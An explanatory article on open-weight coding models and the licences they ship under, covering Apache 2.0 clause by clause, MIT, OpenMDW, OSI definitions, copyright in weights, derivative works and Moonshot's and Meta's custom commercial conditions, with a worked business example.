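# Open-weight coding models and their licences: what Apache 2.0 and other permissive terms change for developers and for safety oversight

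## What is an open-weight coding model, and how does it differ from open-source software?

An open-weight coding model is an AI model that writes and edits software and that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The download consists of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are enough to run it. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, runs only on the servers of its developer or an authorised host, and users send it requests over the internet. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open-weight models made up eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese developers built seven of the eight.

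Developers publish these models under very different terms. Some choose a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets anyone use, modify and resell the model for any purpose on light conditions such as keeping copyright and licence notices. Others write a custom licence, usually with commercial conditions or use restrictions, which ban certain purposes. The licence determines what someone may lawfully do with the weights, but it doesn't change what they are technically able to do once they have the files.

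### What weights are and how people run them

A language model has an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are the numbers used in those operations. To answer a prompt, the software that runs the model splits the text into tokens (short pieces of words or code), converts them to numbers and applies the operations to them. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so even a thousand-line program is generated one token at a time.

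Weights are stored as large files. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up roughly 1.6 terabytes in one copy on Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish models. That copy is split into 96 files of about 17 gigabytes each. The total size is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the space each one takes. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 80 billion parameters, which fill 160 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 40 gigabytes at four bits each. Storing weights in fewer bits is called quantisation, and it lowers hardware demands at the expense of some output quality, as Deutscher explains in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (2026).

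Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3-Coder-Next, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 512 experts, according to its model card (the documentation page that accompanies the files). Ten of them work on any given token, alongside one that is always active, so only 3 billion of the model's 80 billion parameters are used at a time. The machine running the model needs memory for all 80 billion but does the arithmetic of a far smaller model.

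The same design explains how a very large model can run on desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, on two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. The weights alone would need 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so any version that fits into those two machines must be quantised.

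A user can start a smaller model with a couple of commands, which the Qwen card gives in full. One installs a serving program such as vLLM or SGLang, and another downloads the weights and starts a server on the user's own machine. The server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so a developer can switch an existing program to it largely by changing an address. People without the hardware can use an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines and sells access to them. Meta named seven such platforms on the day it released Muse Spark Open. A provider can monitor what its customers do with the model, but neither a provider nor the original developer can monitor a copy on a private machine. The developer also cannot recall that copy or force an update onto it.

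### How a model becomes a coding agent

A model by itself only produces text. It can write a function, but it needs a harness to save the function to a file or test whether it runs. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, prompts and a working environment.

The Qwen card illustrates the mechanism with a simple tool. A program sends the model a request to square 1024, along with a description of a function called square_the_number that states its purpose and its one numerical input. A model trained in tool use responds with structured text that names the function and supplies the number. The harness detects the call, runs the function and adds the result, 1,048,576, to the model's next input. A coding harness works the same way, with tools that read files, edit them, and run commands and tests. The model and harness together form a coding agent when the harness repeats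 this cycle until the tests pass or the model stops.

The harness and the model are separate products, and developers mix them freely. The card's list of compatible software includes Claude Code, which Anthropic built around its own closed models, Alibaba's Qwen Code, and independent tools such as Cline. Meta tried Muse Spark Open in its own harness, Muse Code, on Ice Cubes, an open-source app for the social network Mastodon. The agent fixed bugs, added features and built the whole app, all on local machines.

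Training makes some models much better at programming than others, and "coding model" is a loose term for those whose training emphasised it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes training on many synthetic programming tasks, each with a checkable result and an environment in which the code can run. Other coding models are general-purpose models that their developers trained heavily for programming. Muse Spark Open, for instance, also handles images and video.

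Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples or tasks. This adjusts the weights in small steps to make the wanted outputs more probable. It usually costs a small fraction of the original training and produces a new set of weights, called a derivative model. A software company might fine-tune a model on its in-house code. Developers fine-tune their own models too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the company's October 2026 model as Kimi K3 with much more of this later-stage training. Fine-tuning can also change which requests a model refuses. Meta used it to add safety training to Muse Spark Open before release, and the American startup Reflection AI published its model Beam with tools for measuring how customisation alters both abilities and safety guardrails.

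### The parts of a release

A full release could contain the weights, the inference code that runs them, the training code that produced them, the training data, and the documentation. A developer can license each of these separately or withhold it. When DeepSeek published its first DeepSeek-Coder models in 2023, it released the code under the MIT licence and the weights under its own licence, which restricted how they could be used. Someone who read only the code licence would have missed those restrictions.

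The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository covers weights, configuration files, inference and training code, and documentation as "Software" under one set of terms. It does not list training data. Although it lists training code, it does not oblige Moonshot to publish any, because a licence of this kind grants permissions over whatever the developer chooses to release.

Beam's release is generous, but it includes nothing from before the finished weights. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, puts the model's size at 501 billion parameters. Reflection also supplied several quantised versions, code templates for fine-tuning, settings for popular serving programs, and a small "drafter" model that saves computing by proposing text for Beam to check. These help people run and adapt Beam, but rebuilding it from scratch would also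 require the original training code and an account of the data. Deutscher nonetheless calls Beam open source, as much of the press does with any downloadable model, though software developers use the term more narrowly.

### Open weights and open source

The narrower meaning comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation that reviews software licences against ten published conditions. Under the sixth condition of its *Open Source Definition* (2006), a licence must not stop anyone from using a program in a particular field. The definition gives business and genetic research as examples, but the rule protects unpopular uses too, so a licence that forbids building weapons or writing malware fails, even if the ban is sensible. The rule is strict partly because a modern program may combine hundreds of components, and nobody could keep track of a separate list of banned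 uses for each one. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences meet the condition. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) places Muse Spark Open well outside open source in the strict sense because it comes with an acceptable-use policy.

Another condition is harder to apply to AI. Open-source software must include its source code, in the form that a programmer would prefer for making changes. In ordinary software, programmers fix bugs in the code they wrote, then use a compiler to turn it into a machine-readable file. Weights are like the compiled file in that a process generates them and nobody can find a faulty line and correct it. Yet people often modify weights by fine-tuning, and very few could afford to retrain a large model from scratch, so one can argue that the weights are already the preferred form.

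The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* starts from the question of how someone would fix a buggy AI system. Its answer includes the software used to prepare the data and train the model, as well as the results of training. If a coding model keeps suggesting an insecure function because its training data was full of it, a developer can suppress the behaviour by fine-tuning, but tracing its origin and training a model that never acquires it requires knowledge of the data.

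OSI released the resulting definition in October 2024, at a time when, in the words of the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, there was "a flood of models claiming to be 'open.'" It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. To make those freedoms usable, Open Source Initiative rules require the developer to provide:

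- the parameters, under terms that OSI approves;
- the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The last item, often called the data recipe, describes where all the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It also lists which data is public or available from third parties, and where to get it. The developer does not have to release data it cannot share, so outsiders have to trust its description of that data. Slides on the definition from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open-source practice inside organisations, include the line "We want medical Open Source AI", and patient records are a clear example of data that a developer could describe but not publish.

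The same slides list Llama, Mixtral and Granite as models that do not comply. Mistral released Mixtral under Apache 2.0, and IBM did the same with Granite, but an approved licence on the weights is only one of several requirements.

Leading developers have mostly not met the data requirement. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe. Mozilla prints the ten conditions for open-source software beside this result, but the data requirement comes from the separate AI definition. Outside those sixteen, Mozilla's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry an OSI-approved licence, and warns that this does not make them open-source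 AI. Users may do almost anything with these models but have no way to check what went into them.

### From StarCoder to the licences of 2026

The early coding models had restrictive licences. BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released StarCoder in May 2023 and also published its training data, but the model's licence prohibited certain uses. Meta released Code Llama in August 2023 under a "community licence" that included an acceptable-use policy and required the very largest companies to get separate permission. Permissive terms spread over the next two years. Alibaba released most of its Qwen2.5-Coder models under Apache 2.0 in 2024, and DeepSeek chose MIT for its R1 model in January 2025. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, under Apache 2.0, as Fortune (2025) reported. Custom licences returned for high-end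 models in 2026. LabIndex's *Kimi K2.7 Code* entry records a modified MIT licence for that Moonshot model. Moonshot wrote a licence named after the larger Kimi K3 for that model, with conditions for large hosting businesses and large products.

Alibaba and Meta now license their models differently by size, and the ones that fit on an ordinary workstation tend to have more permissive terms. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that Alibaba's small model is free for commercial use, while its 2.4-trillion-parameter model comes with conditions. Mixpeek, a software company, lists Meta's 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 and Muse Spark Open under Meta's own Muse Model License.

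| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters (total / active) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Alibaba | February 2026 | 80 billion / 3 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | August 2026 | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | August 2026 | 27 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | Moonshot AI | 2026 | 1 trillion / 32 billion | Modified MIT |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Kimi K3 License |
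| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | August 2026 | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | Custom terms |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October 2026 | 816 billion / 42 billion | Muse Model License |

Developers often announce a model before they upload its weights, so its release date can be ambiguous. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November. Until the upload, users could reach the model only through Moonshot's services, as with any closed model.

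Licence labels need checking against the licence text. DataNorth's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.8-27B* confirms from the licence file that the model is under Apache 2.0. A user on Qwen3-Coder-Next's discussion page pointed out that the model card declares Apache 2.0 but links to a licence file that does not exist. NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K3 on a trial service, labels the licence "Modified MIT License", but the file Moonshot ships is titled "Kimi K3 License" and sets revenue thresholds that are not in the standard MIT text.

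## What does Apache 2.0 allow and require when the licensed thing is a model?

Apache 2.0 allows almost any use of a model, and its conditions apply only to people who pass copies on. The Apache Software Foundation approved the licence in 2004 for software, and several of its terms fit weights badly. This is a limited problem for most users because it mainly creates doubt about whether a developer could enforce the conditions. Users face larger risks because the licence contains no promise that the model is free of other people's rights and no commitment to help if someone sues.

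### The licence clause by clause

SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), an entry in a standard catalogue of licence texts, contains the licence's nine sections. Section 1 defines the "Work" as whatever the licensor releases under the licence, and a "Contributor" as the licensor or anyone whose material the licensor has accepted into the Work. For Qwen3.8-27B, the licensor is Alibaba.

In section 2 of Apache 2.0, each contributor grants a copyright licence that is "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable". It covers copying the work, making derivative works, and publicly displaying, performing, sublicensing and distributing either. A company can therefore download a model, fine-tune it and run it for thousands of employees without paying or telling the developer. It doesn't have to publish the fine-tuned weights, and the licence has no list of banned uses.

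Section 3 adds a patent licence. A patent owner can stop others from using an invention even if they copied nothing, so permission to copy the files is not enough if running the model uses a patented method. Suppose the developer of a mixture-of-experts model has patented the model's method for routing tokens to experts. Everyone who runs the model uses that method, and section 3 gives them permission. The licence covers only patents that the contributor can license and that its contribution necessarily infringes, alone or combined with the rest of the work. It does not protect users against another company's patents.

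A user who sues anyone claiming that the work infringes a patent loses this patent licence on the day of filing but keeps the copyright licence. This includes counterclaims, so a company can lose its patent licence while defending itself against someone else's lawsuit. Under the licence, all companies under common control count as one user, so a parent company could lose its patent licence if a subsidiary sues.

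Section 4 sets four conditions for anyone who distributes copies, modified or not. They must:

- give every recipient a copy of the licence;
- make sure that modified files carry prominent notices of the change;
- keep the original's copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in the source form of any derivative work, apart from notices that no longer apply;
- pass on the attribution notices from the original's NOTICE file, if it has one.

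These conditions are routine for ordinary software. The Apache Software Foundation, in *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004), advises developers to put the text in a file called LICENSE and to consider adding a NOTICE file. The second condition, that changed files carry a notice, is harder to apply to models. Fine-tuning can change numbers in every weight file, and people are unlikely to open a 17-gigabyte file to read a notice. Safetensors, the usual file format for weights, has a header that can hold a short text note, so a developer can put the notice there and repeat it in the model card. It's unclear whether the model card alone would be enough.

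In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case about software for model trains, a US appeals court held that a copyright owner can sue for infringement when someone breaks the conditions of an open-source licence, which can be more serious than an ordinary breach of contract. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, argue that reuse may also fall outside the licence when a repository has a permissive label but no licence text, as was the case for 95.8% of the permissively labelled models they checked. If the developer applied the label, a user still has a good argument that the developer meant to grant the licence. Someone who redistributes the model without the licence text is in a weaker position, because supplying that text is Apache 2.0's first condition for redistribution.

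Section 4 also lets distributors put their own modifications, or a derivative work as a whole, under different terms. A company can sell its fine-tuned version under a proprietary licence if it meets the four conditions. Copyleft licences such as the GPL require anyone who distributes a derivative work to keep it under the same licence.

The remaining sections mostly protect the developer. Section 5 puts contributions to the project under the same licence unless the contributor states otherwise. Section 6 withholds trademark rights, so a seller may state that a product builds on Qwen but may not brand it as Qwen. Under sections 7 and 8, contributors supply the work "as is", with no warranty that it works or that it doesn't infringe anyone's rights. They also exclude liability for damages except where the law forbids that, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Section 9 lets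 a distributor sell a warranty or an indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's legal losses), but the distributor does so at its own risk and must protect the original contributors from any resulting claims.

### How MIT and OpenMDW differ

The MIT licence is a few sentences long. It gives permission to use, copy, modify, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software, on the single condition that all copies or substantial portions include the copyright notice and the licence text. It doesn't mention patents. Many lawyers think permission to "use" and "sell" something implies permission under the licensor's patents, but a user would have to persuade a court of that. An Apache user can rely on section 3 instead. The difference matters most when a model comes from a company with many patents.

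The Linux Foundation developed OpenMDW, a permissive licence for AI models, with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others, according to Hugging Face's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License*. The foundation published version 1.0 in 2025 and version 1.1 in May 2026. Dolan (2026) submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative on the foundation's behalf. In the submission, *For Approval*, Dolan explains that the parts of a model release may fall under different kinds of intellectual property, and that academic researchers found it hard to work out which licence to use for which part. OpenMDW covers everything the developer provides under it, along with any copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights.

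| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW-1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Software and its documentation | A "work of authorship" | Models and related data, documentation and software |
| Patent licence | None stated | Stated | Stated |
| Conditions for sharing copies | Keep the notice and licence | Supply the licence, mark changes, keep notices, pass on NOTICE text | Keep the licence and notices |
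| Effect of suing over the work | None stated | A patent suit ends the patent licence | A patent or copyright suit ends all rights, unless it responds to a suit |
| Model outputs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No restrictions |

The rule on lawsuits has been the main obstacle in the OSI's review. Two points were still in dispute at the end of August, according to another reviewer's summary that Fontana (2026) replied to in *For Approval*: whether an open-source licence should end because of a copyright suit, and which materials a user then loses. This matters particularly for coding models because a software company that found its own code in a model's training data and sued over it would lose its right to use that model, unless the other side had sued first. Dolan defended the rule on the grounds that such a company could still seek damages and an injunction, and argued that an exception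 for good-faith lawsuits would be unworkable because every plaintiff claims to be acting in good faith.

Use of OpenMDW is growing from a small base. The project's own website listed 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers in August, including coding models (OpenMDW, 2026). NVIDIA uses it for its Nemotron models and Poolside for Laguna S 2.1. The older licences remain far more common. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 223 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 were under Apache 2.0 and 63 were under MIT.

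### Does copyright protect weights at all?

A copyright licence permits things the owner could otherwise forbid. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, copyright law doesn't stop anyone who has the files from copying them, even without the notices.

Chae and colleagues report no settled precedent on whether model weights can be copyrighted, but think it unlikely because copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the training data, architecture and training settings, but an optimisation procedure calculates the billions of weights. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, also consider weights largely uncopyrightable and question whether there is anything to license.

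In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a US appeals court held that copyright protects machine-readable code, which, like model weights, people don't write by hand. But a compiler translates a program that someone wrote, so the compiled code still expresses that person's choices. It's harder to identify a text that weights translate. A developer could instead compare training to photography. A camera records the image, but the photographer's choices can make it original, and choosing and filtering training data might do the same for a model. Courts haven't settled which comparison is right.

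*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi, 2024) proposes a different theory. It treats training as data compression, which would make the weights a copy or a derivative work of the works in the training data. Those works' authors would then have a claim over the model, and a licence from the model's developer alone would not be enough. The paper also suggests that developers, including those who fine-tune, could hold the EU's database right, which protects investment in a collection even if nothing about it is creative. One difficulty is that EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight has no meaning outside the model. The United States has no equivalent right.

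Contract law is a weak substitute because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, and a person who gets the weights from a friend or a mirror site may never have agreed to anything. Trade secret law doesn't help either because, as Dolan notes, publishing something destroys its secrecy.

Most organisations act as if copyright applies to models, which The Turing Way's guide for researchers, *Licensing Machine Learning models*, describes as a calculated risk. The assumption carries little risk for someone using an Apache 2.0 model, because the licence grants permission if copyright exists and the user doesn't need permission if it doesn't. The developer has more to lose, since without copyright it may be unable to enforce even the requirement to keep its name on the files.

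Apache 2.0's patent licence covers the "Work" and each "Contribution", which the licence defines as works of authorship. If weights are not works of authorship, a patent owner suing a user could argue that its patent grant never covered them. A court might well reject that argument from a company that had released the model under Apache 2.0, but OpenMDW avoids the problem by explicitly naming a model's parameters.

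### What counts as source form?

Apache 2.0 defines "Source" form as the preferred form for making modifications, and "Object" form as the result of mechanically transforming the source. Weights could plausibly count as either. The distinction matters little under Apache 2.0, because a developer can distribute either form without the other. Under the GPL, a distributor must provide the source, and so might have to hand over training data.

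The distinction affects only the third redistribution condition, which requires people to keep notices in the source form of a derivative work. If weights are object form, someone who distributes only weights could argue that this condition doesn't apply. They would still have to supply the licence, mark changed files and pass on any NOTICE text. Keeping the notices takes little effort, so few distributors have a reason to test the argument.

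### Which modified models are derivative works?

Apache 2.0 defines a derivative work as one based on the original and whose changes, taken as a whole, are an original work of authorship. It excludes works that "remain separable from, or merely link" to the original's interfaces. Courts have interpreted such language for software, but its application to models is largely untested.

A fully fine-tuned model is the clearest case of a derivative work, because it starts from the original model's weights and keeps that model's structure and most of its abilities. Franceschelli and colleagues regard it as a derivative of both the original model and the fine-tuning data. Apache 2.0's notice conditions cover modified copies of the work as well as derivative works. They would therefore still apply to a distributor if the changes did not count as original authorship because an algorithm made them.

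An adapter is harder to classify. To make one, a developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that the serving software adds to them. In the usual method, LoRA, a layer with a weight matrix W behaves as if its weights were W + BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The developer can publish the adapter without any of the original weights.

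One can argue that such an adapter is separable from the model, like a plug-in, and needs no licence from the model's developer. But training fits an adapter to the exact numbers in one model, and it is useless with any other, so its connection is closer than a link to an interface. The argument no longer applies once someone merges the adapter into the weights, because the result is a modified copy of the whole model.

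If an automatic tool compressed the weights, the result contains no new creative choices, so it seems to be a copy of the full-precision weights, perhaps in object form, rather than a derivative work. The redistribution conditions apply either way.

A distilled model is trained on another model's outputs, as when a developer trains a small model on a large coding model's answers to thousands of problems. The small model contains none of the large model's weights, so its developer has copied nothing that the licence on those weights covers. Chae and colleagues still include distilled models among the cases where it is uncertain what counts as a derivative work. If outputs were derivative works of the weights, as Franceschelli and colleagues propose, a model trained on those outputs could be one too.

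Some developers prohibit distillation in their terms rather than relying on copyright. Henderson and Lemley cite the Llama 2 licence, which barred people from using the model's output to improve other large language models, and similar rules at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Apache 2.0 has no such term. Weights and outputs can raise separate licensing questions, as with DeepSeek's distilled models, which the company made by training open models from Alibaba and Meta on output from its own R1. According to Chae and colleagues, users of these models must follow both DeepSeek's MIT licence and the terms of the underlying Alibaba or Meta model.

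### Why a developer cannot take the licence back

The copyright and patent grants in Apache 2.0 are both irrevocable, except that the patent lawsuit described in section 3 of the licence ends some rights. A developer can delete a model from Hugging Face or stop supporting it, but people who already have a copy may keep using it.

Users may also pass the model on. Each recipient gets a licence directly from the contributors, so someone who downloads an old version from a mirror site a year later has the same rights as someone who got it from the developer on release day. A developer who discovers a dangerous ability or a serious flaw can publish a corrected model and ask people to switch, but has no right under the licence to make them stop using the old one.

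Apache 2.0 does not commit a developer to release future versions or other models under the same terms, and Alibaba's custom terms for Qwen3.8-Max do not affect the Apache licence of Qwen3.8-27B. A developer can also offer an existing model under a new licence. Arcee AI, an American developer, first released its Trinity models under Apache 2.0, then announced in *Trinity is moving to OpenMDW-1.1* that the entire family, including compressed versions, would change licence. Anyone with an earlier copy can still rely on Apache 2.0. Similarly, according to a message in the OSI's review thread, *For Approval*, a revision of OpenMDW would not apply to models already in circulation, because they keep the licence text they came with.

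Apache 2.0 states that its copyright licence is irrevocable. The MIT licence doesn't, and lawyers have occasionally debated whether a licensor could withdraw it. A court would probably protect a user who had built a product in reliance on the MIT licence.

All of this assumes that whoever granted the licence had the right to do so. If someone uploads another company's model and labels it Apache 2.0, the label gives users no rights against the real owner, even though the licence is worded as permanent.

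### Code the model writes and code it learned from

Applying Apache 2.0 to a model's weights doesn't give the developer ownership of the code the model generates, or guarantee that the user owns it. In the United States, code that a model writes on its own probably has no copyright, for the same reason that weights may have none. *Notice requirement for model output* (Smith, 2025), a lawyer's contribution to an earlier OSI discussion, contrasts this with the United Kingdom, where the law recognises copyright in computer-generated works. A programmer who substantially edits or arranges generated code can own those contributions. A company can also keep its code secret, but if purely generated code leaks in the United States, the company may struggle to stop competitors from copying it.

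Generated code can also belong to someone else. Coding models are trained on a lot of public software, much of it under licences with conditions, and they sometimes reproduce passages closely. If a model outputs a long function from a GPL program, the Apache licence on the weights doesn't remove the GPL from that function. Chae and colleagues point out that owners of training data may still bring claims when the weights are under a permissive licence, and that users bear the uncertainty.

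In *Doe v. GitHub*, the best-known case about coding models, a group of programmers sued GitHub, its parent Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022 over Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public repositories. They accused the companies of breaking open-source licences and removing copyright information. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed the claim about copyright information because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code, but allowed an immediate appeal on whether the law requires identical copies. The claim about open-source licences survived. The programmers did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement, so the case may never settle whether a developer can train on licensed code without permission.

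American courts have considered that question for other kinds of text, and Jewitt and colleagues cite two rulings from 2025 with different outcomes. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the court accepted that training Llama on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, an exception to copyright, because the plaintiffs hadn't produced enough evidence of harm to the market for their work. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the court rejected fair use for a company that had trained a competing legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' material. Competition with the original seems to be important in both rulings. A general coding model competes less directly with the programmers whose work it learned from than Ross did with Thomson Reuters, so neither case closely matches it.

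European courts have differed on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works used in training. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court decided that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the training photographs. In a case against the music generator Suno, a Munich court accepted outputs from simple prompts as evidence that the model's parameters retained protected songs. If courts applied the Munich reasoning to a coding model that had memorised programs, downloading its weights could count as copying those programs. The Apache licence would not be a defence, because the model's developer cannot give permission on behalf of the programs' owners.

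### A worked example

Suppose a company that sells accounting software downloads Qwen3.8-27B from Alibaba and fine-tunes it on its private code. Its programmers use the fine-tuned model for a year, and then the company builds it into a product that helps customers write their own reports and extensions.

| Step | What Apache 2.0 requires | Main risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Download the model | Nothing | The licence label could be wrong |
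| Fine-tune it on private code | Nothing | Clients or suppliers may own some of the code |
| Use it internally | Nothing | Generated code may be insecure or copied |
| Offer it as an online service | Nothing | Customers may bring claims over its output |
| Ship the weights to customers | The four redistribution conditions | Customers could extract private code |

Before it starts, the company should read the licence file and keep a dated copy with the weights it downloaded. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, recommends tracing a model's origin and licensing history as far as possible, particularly if someone else has modified it. The company gets these files directly from Alibaba, so it has less to trace.

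Fine-tuning gives Alibaba no rights over the company's code. Section 5 covers only material that someone intentionally submits to the project, and the company submits nothing. The company still needs to check its own rights to the training material. Vondran Legal, another law firm, suggests asking whether the organisation has rights to all of its fine-tuning material, whether any contract forbids machine learning, and whether any of the material is confidential. A private codebase often contains client work and third-party libraries. It may also contain passwords and access keys, which the company should remove before training because the model could memorise them.

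Internal use doesn't trigger the redistribution conditions. Since the licence treats companies under common control as one user, sharing the model with a majority-owned subsidiary should not trigger them either. Giving a copy to an outside contractor probably would, but the company can meet the conditions by including the licence and notices. Cooley advises human review and automated scanning of generated code for security flaws and open-source material, and a company that runs the model itself has to arrange both.

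If the product runs on the company's servers, customers receive the model's answers but not its weights, so the four conditions still don't apply. They apply if the product installs the model on customers' machines. The company must then include the Apache text, mark the files it changed, keep Alibaba's notices and reproduce any NOTICE text. It can put its fine-tuned version under its own commercial terms and doesn't have to publish the fine-tuning data. It may mention that the product builds on Qwen3.8-27B, but the product needs its own brand name.

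Shipping the weights could also expose private code the model was trained on. Customers can prompt the model as often as they like without the company seeing the prompts, and some prompts could make it reproduce pieces of that code. The company could avoid this by training a separate version for customers using only code it is willing to reveal.

The most expensive problem would be a claim from a third party, for example a programmer who finds their GPL code in the accounting product. Many closed-model providers promise to cover customers whose output leads to an infringement claim, usually on condition that they use the built-in filters, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Apache 2.0 includes no such promise, so the accounting company would have to pay its own lawyers and any damages, and either remove the code or comply with the code's licence. Cooley notes that some inference providers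 may offer contractual protection, but using one would mean sending prompts, and perhaps the company's fine-tuned weights, to another business. The company's own customers may also ask for an indemnity. Section 9 allows the company to give them one, but it would bear the cost alone and would have to protect Alibaba from any resulting claim.

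## What do licences with added conditions demand, and do they put developers off?

The commercial conditions in custom licences mainly affect companies that sell access to a model. Most other companies can use Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open for free, although some must display the model's name. The licence for MiniMax M2.7, from the Chinese company MiniMax, is much stricter and requires written permission for any commercial use. Conditions like these have not visibly kept developers away from the strongest models so far, but the evidence is weak because much of it concerns people who use a model through a hosting company and never deal with its licence.

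### Moonshot's terms, from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the standard MIT text with one extra paragraph. According to the copy in the licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, listed as *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, commercial products with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2" on their user interface. The companies behind them don't have to pay Moonshot or ask its permission, and the catalogue classes the licence as permissive. Both thresholds apply to the product, so a bank with billions in revenue could use K2 in a minor app without displaying the name.

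The licence in Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, published in July 2026, keeps this display rule and its thresholds but substitutes the new model's name. It also adds a rule about "Model as a Service", which means giving outsiders access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, in a way that lets them exercise "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The typical case is an inference provider whose customers send their own prompts to a model through an API.

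A company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it meets both of these conditions:

- it or one of its affiliates runs a Model as a Service business;
- its revenue and that of its affiliates add up to more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

The second condition counts all the group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. Interconnected, a blog that analysed the licence on the day Moonshot released the weights, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The K2 licence only required a company to add a label, and only once a single product earned the equivalent of $240 million a year.

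The new rule's wording is broader than the limit on reselling K3 that Interconnected describes, because the first condition applies whichever model a company hosts. A cloud company that sells access only to Qwen models would still need Moonshot's agreement to use K3 for a feature in its own accounting app if it were over the revenue threshold.

The licence's definition of Model as a Service excludes two activities. One is offering an end-user product that confines the model to specific features or a harness, which should cover most coding assistants. The other is relaying requests to a model that someone else hosts, so a company can offer K3 without running it.

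Two kinds of use are exempt from both the agreement and the display rule. The first is use through Moonshot's own products or a hosting partner that Moonshot has certified. The second is internal use, which the licence defines narrowly as use that doesn't make the model, its outputs or its capabilities available to third parties. If a company's programmers use K3 to write part of a program that the company then sells, customers receive some of the model's output, so on a literal reading the use isn't internal.

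Most software companies can ignore this problem. If no company in their group runs a hosting business, the agreement rule doesn't apply and they don't need the exemption. Programmers at a large cloud company can safely use K3 for experiments and in-house tools, but the company should ask Moonshot before they use it to write code for a product.

The licence doesn't require Moonshot to offer an agreement, and it sets no price for one. Moonshot can therefore charge different hosts different amounts, or refuse a host altogether.

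The same terms may not apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in a separate repository in November 2026. TechNode reported that Huawei had prepared software for running that model on its own AI hardware, but this doesn't show whether a host needs a contract. The K3 licence covers only the K3 release, and Moonshot has already tightened its terms once between versions, so companies need to read the licence that comes with K3.1 Pro.

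### Meta's Muse Model License

Meta's older commercial condition affected only a few very large companies. The *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for a model released in 2024, required companies to request a licence if they and their affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users. Meta measured this at the model's release date, so a company that passed the limit later was unaffected. The K3 test covers any 12-month period, so a start-up can build its business on the model and later grow large enough for the condition to apply.

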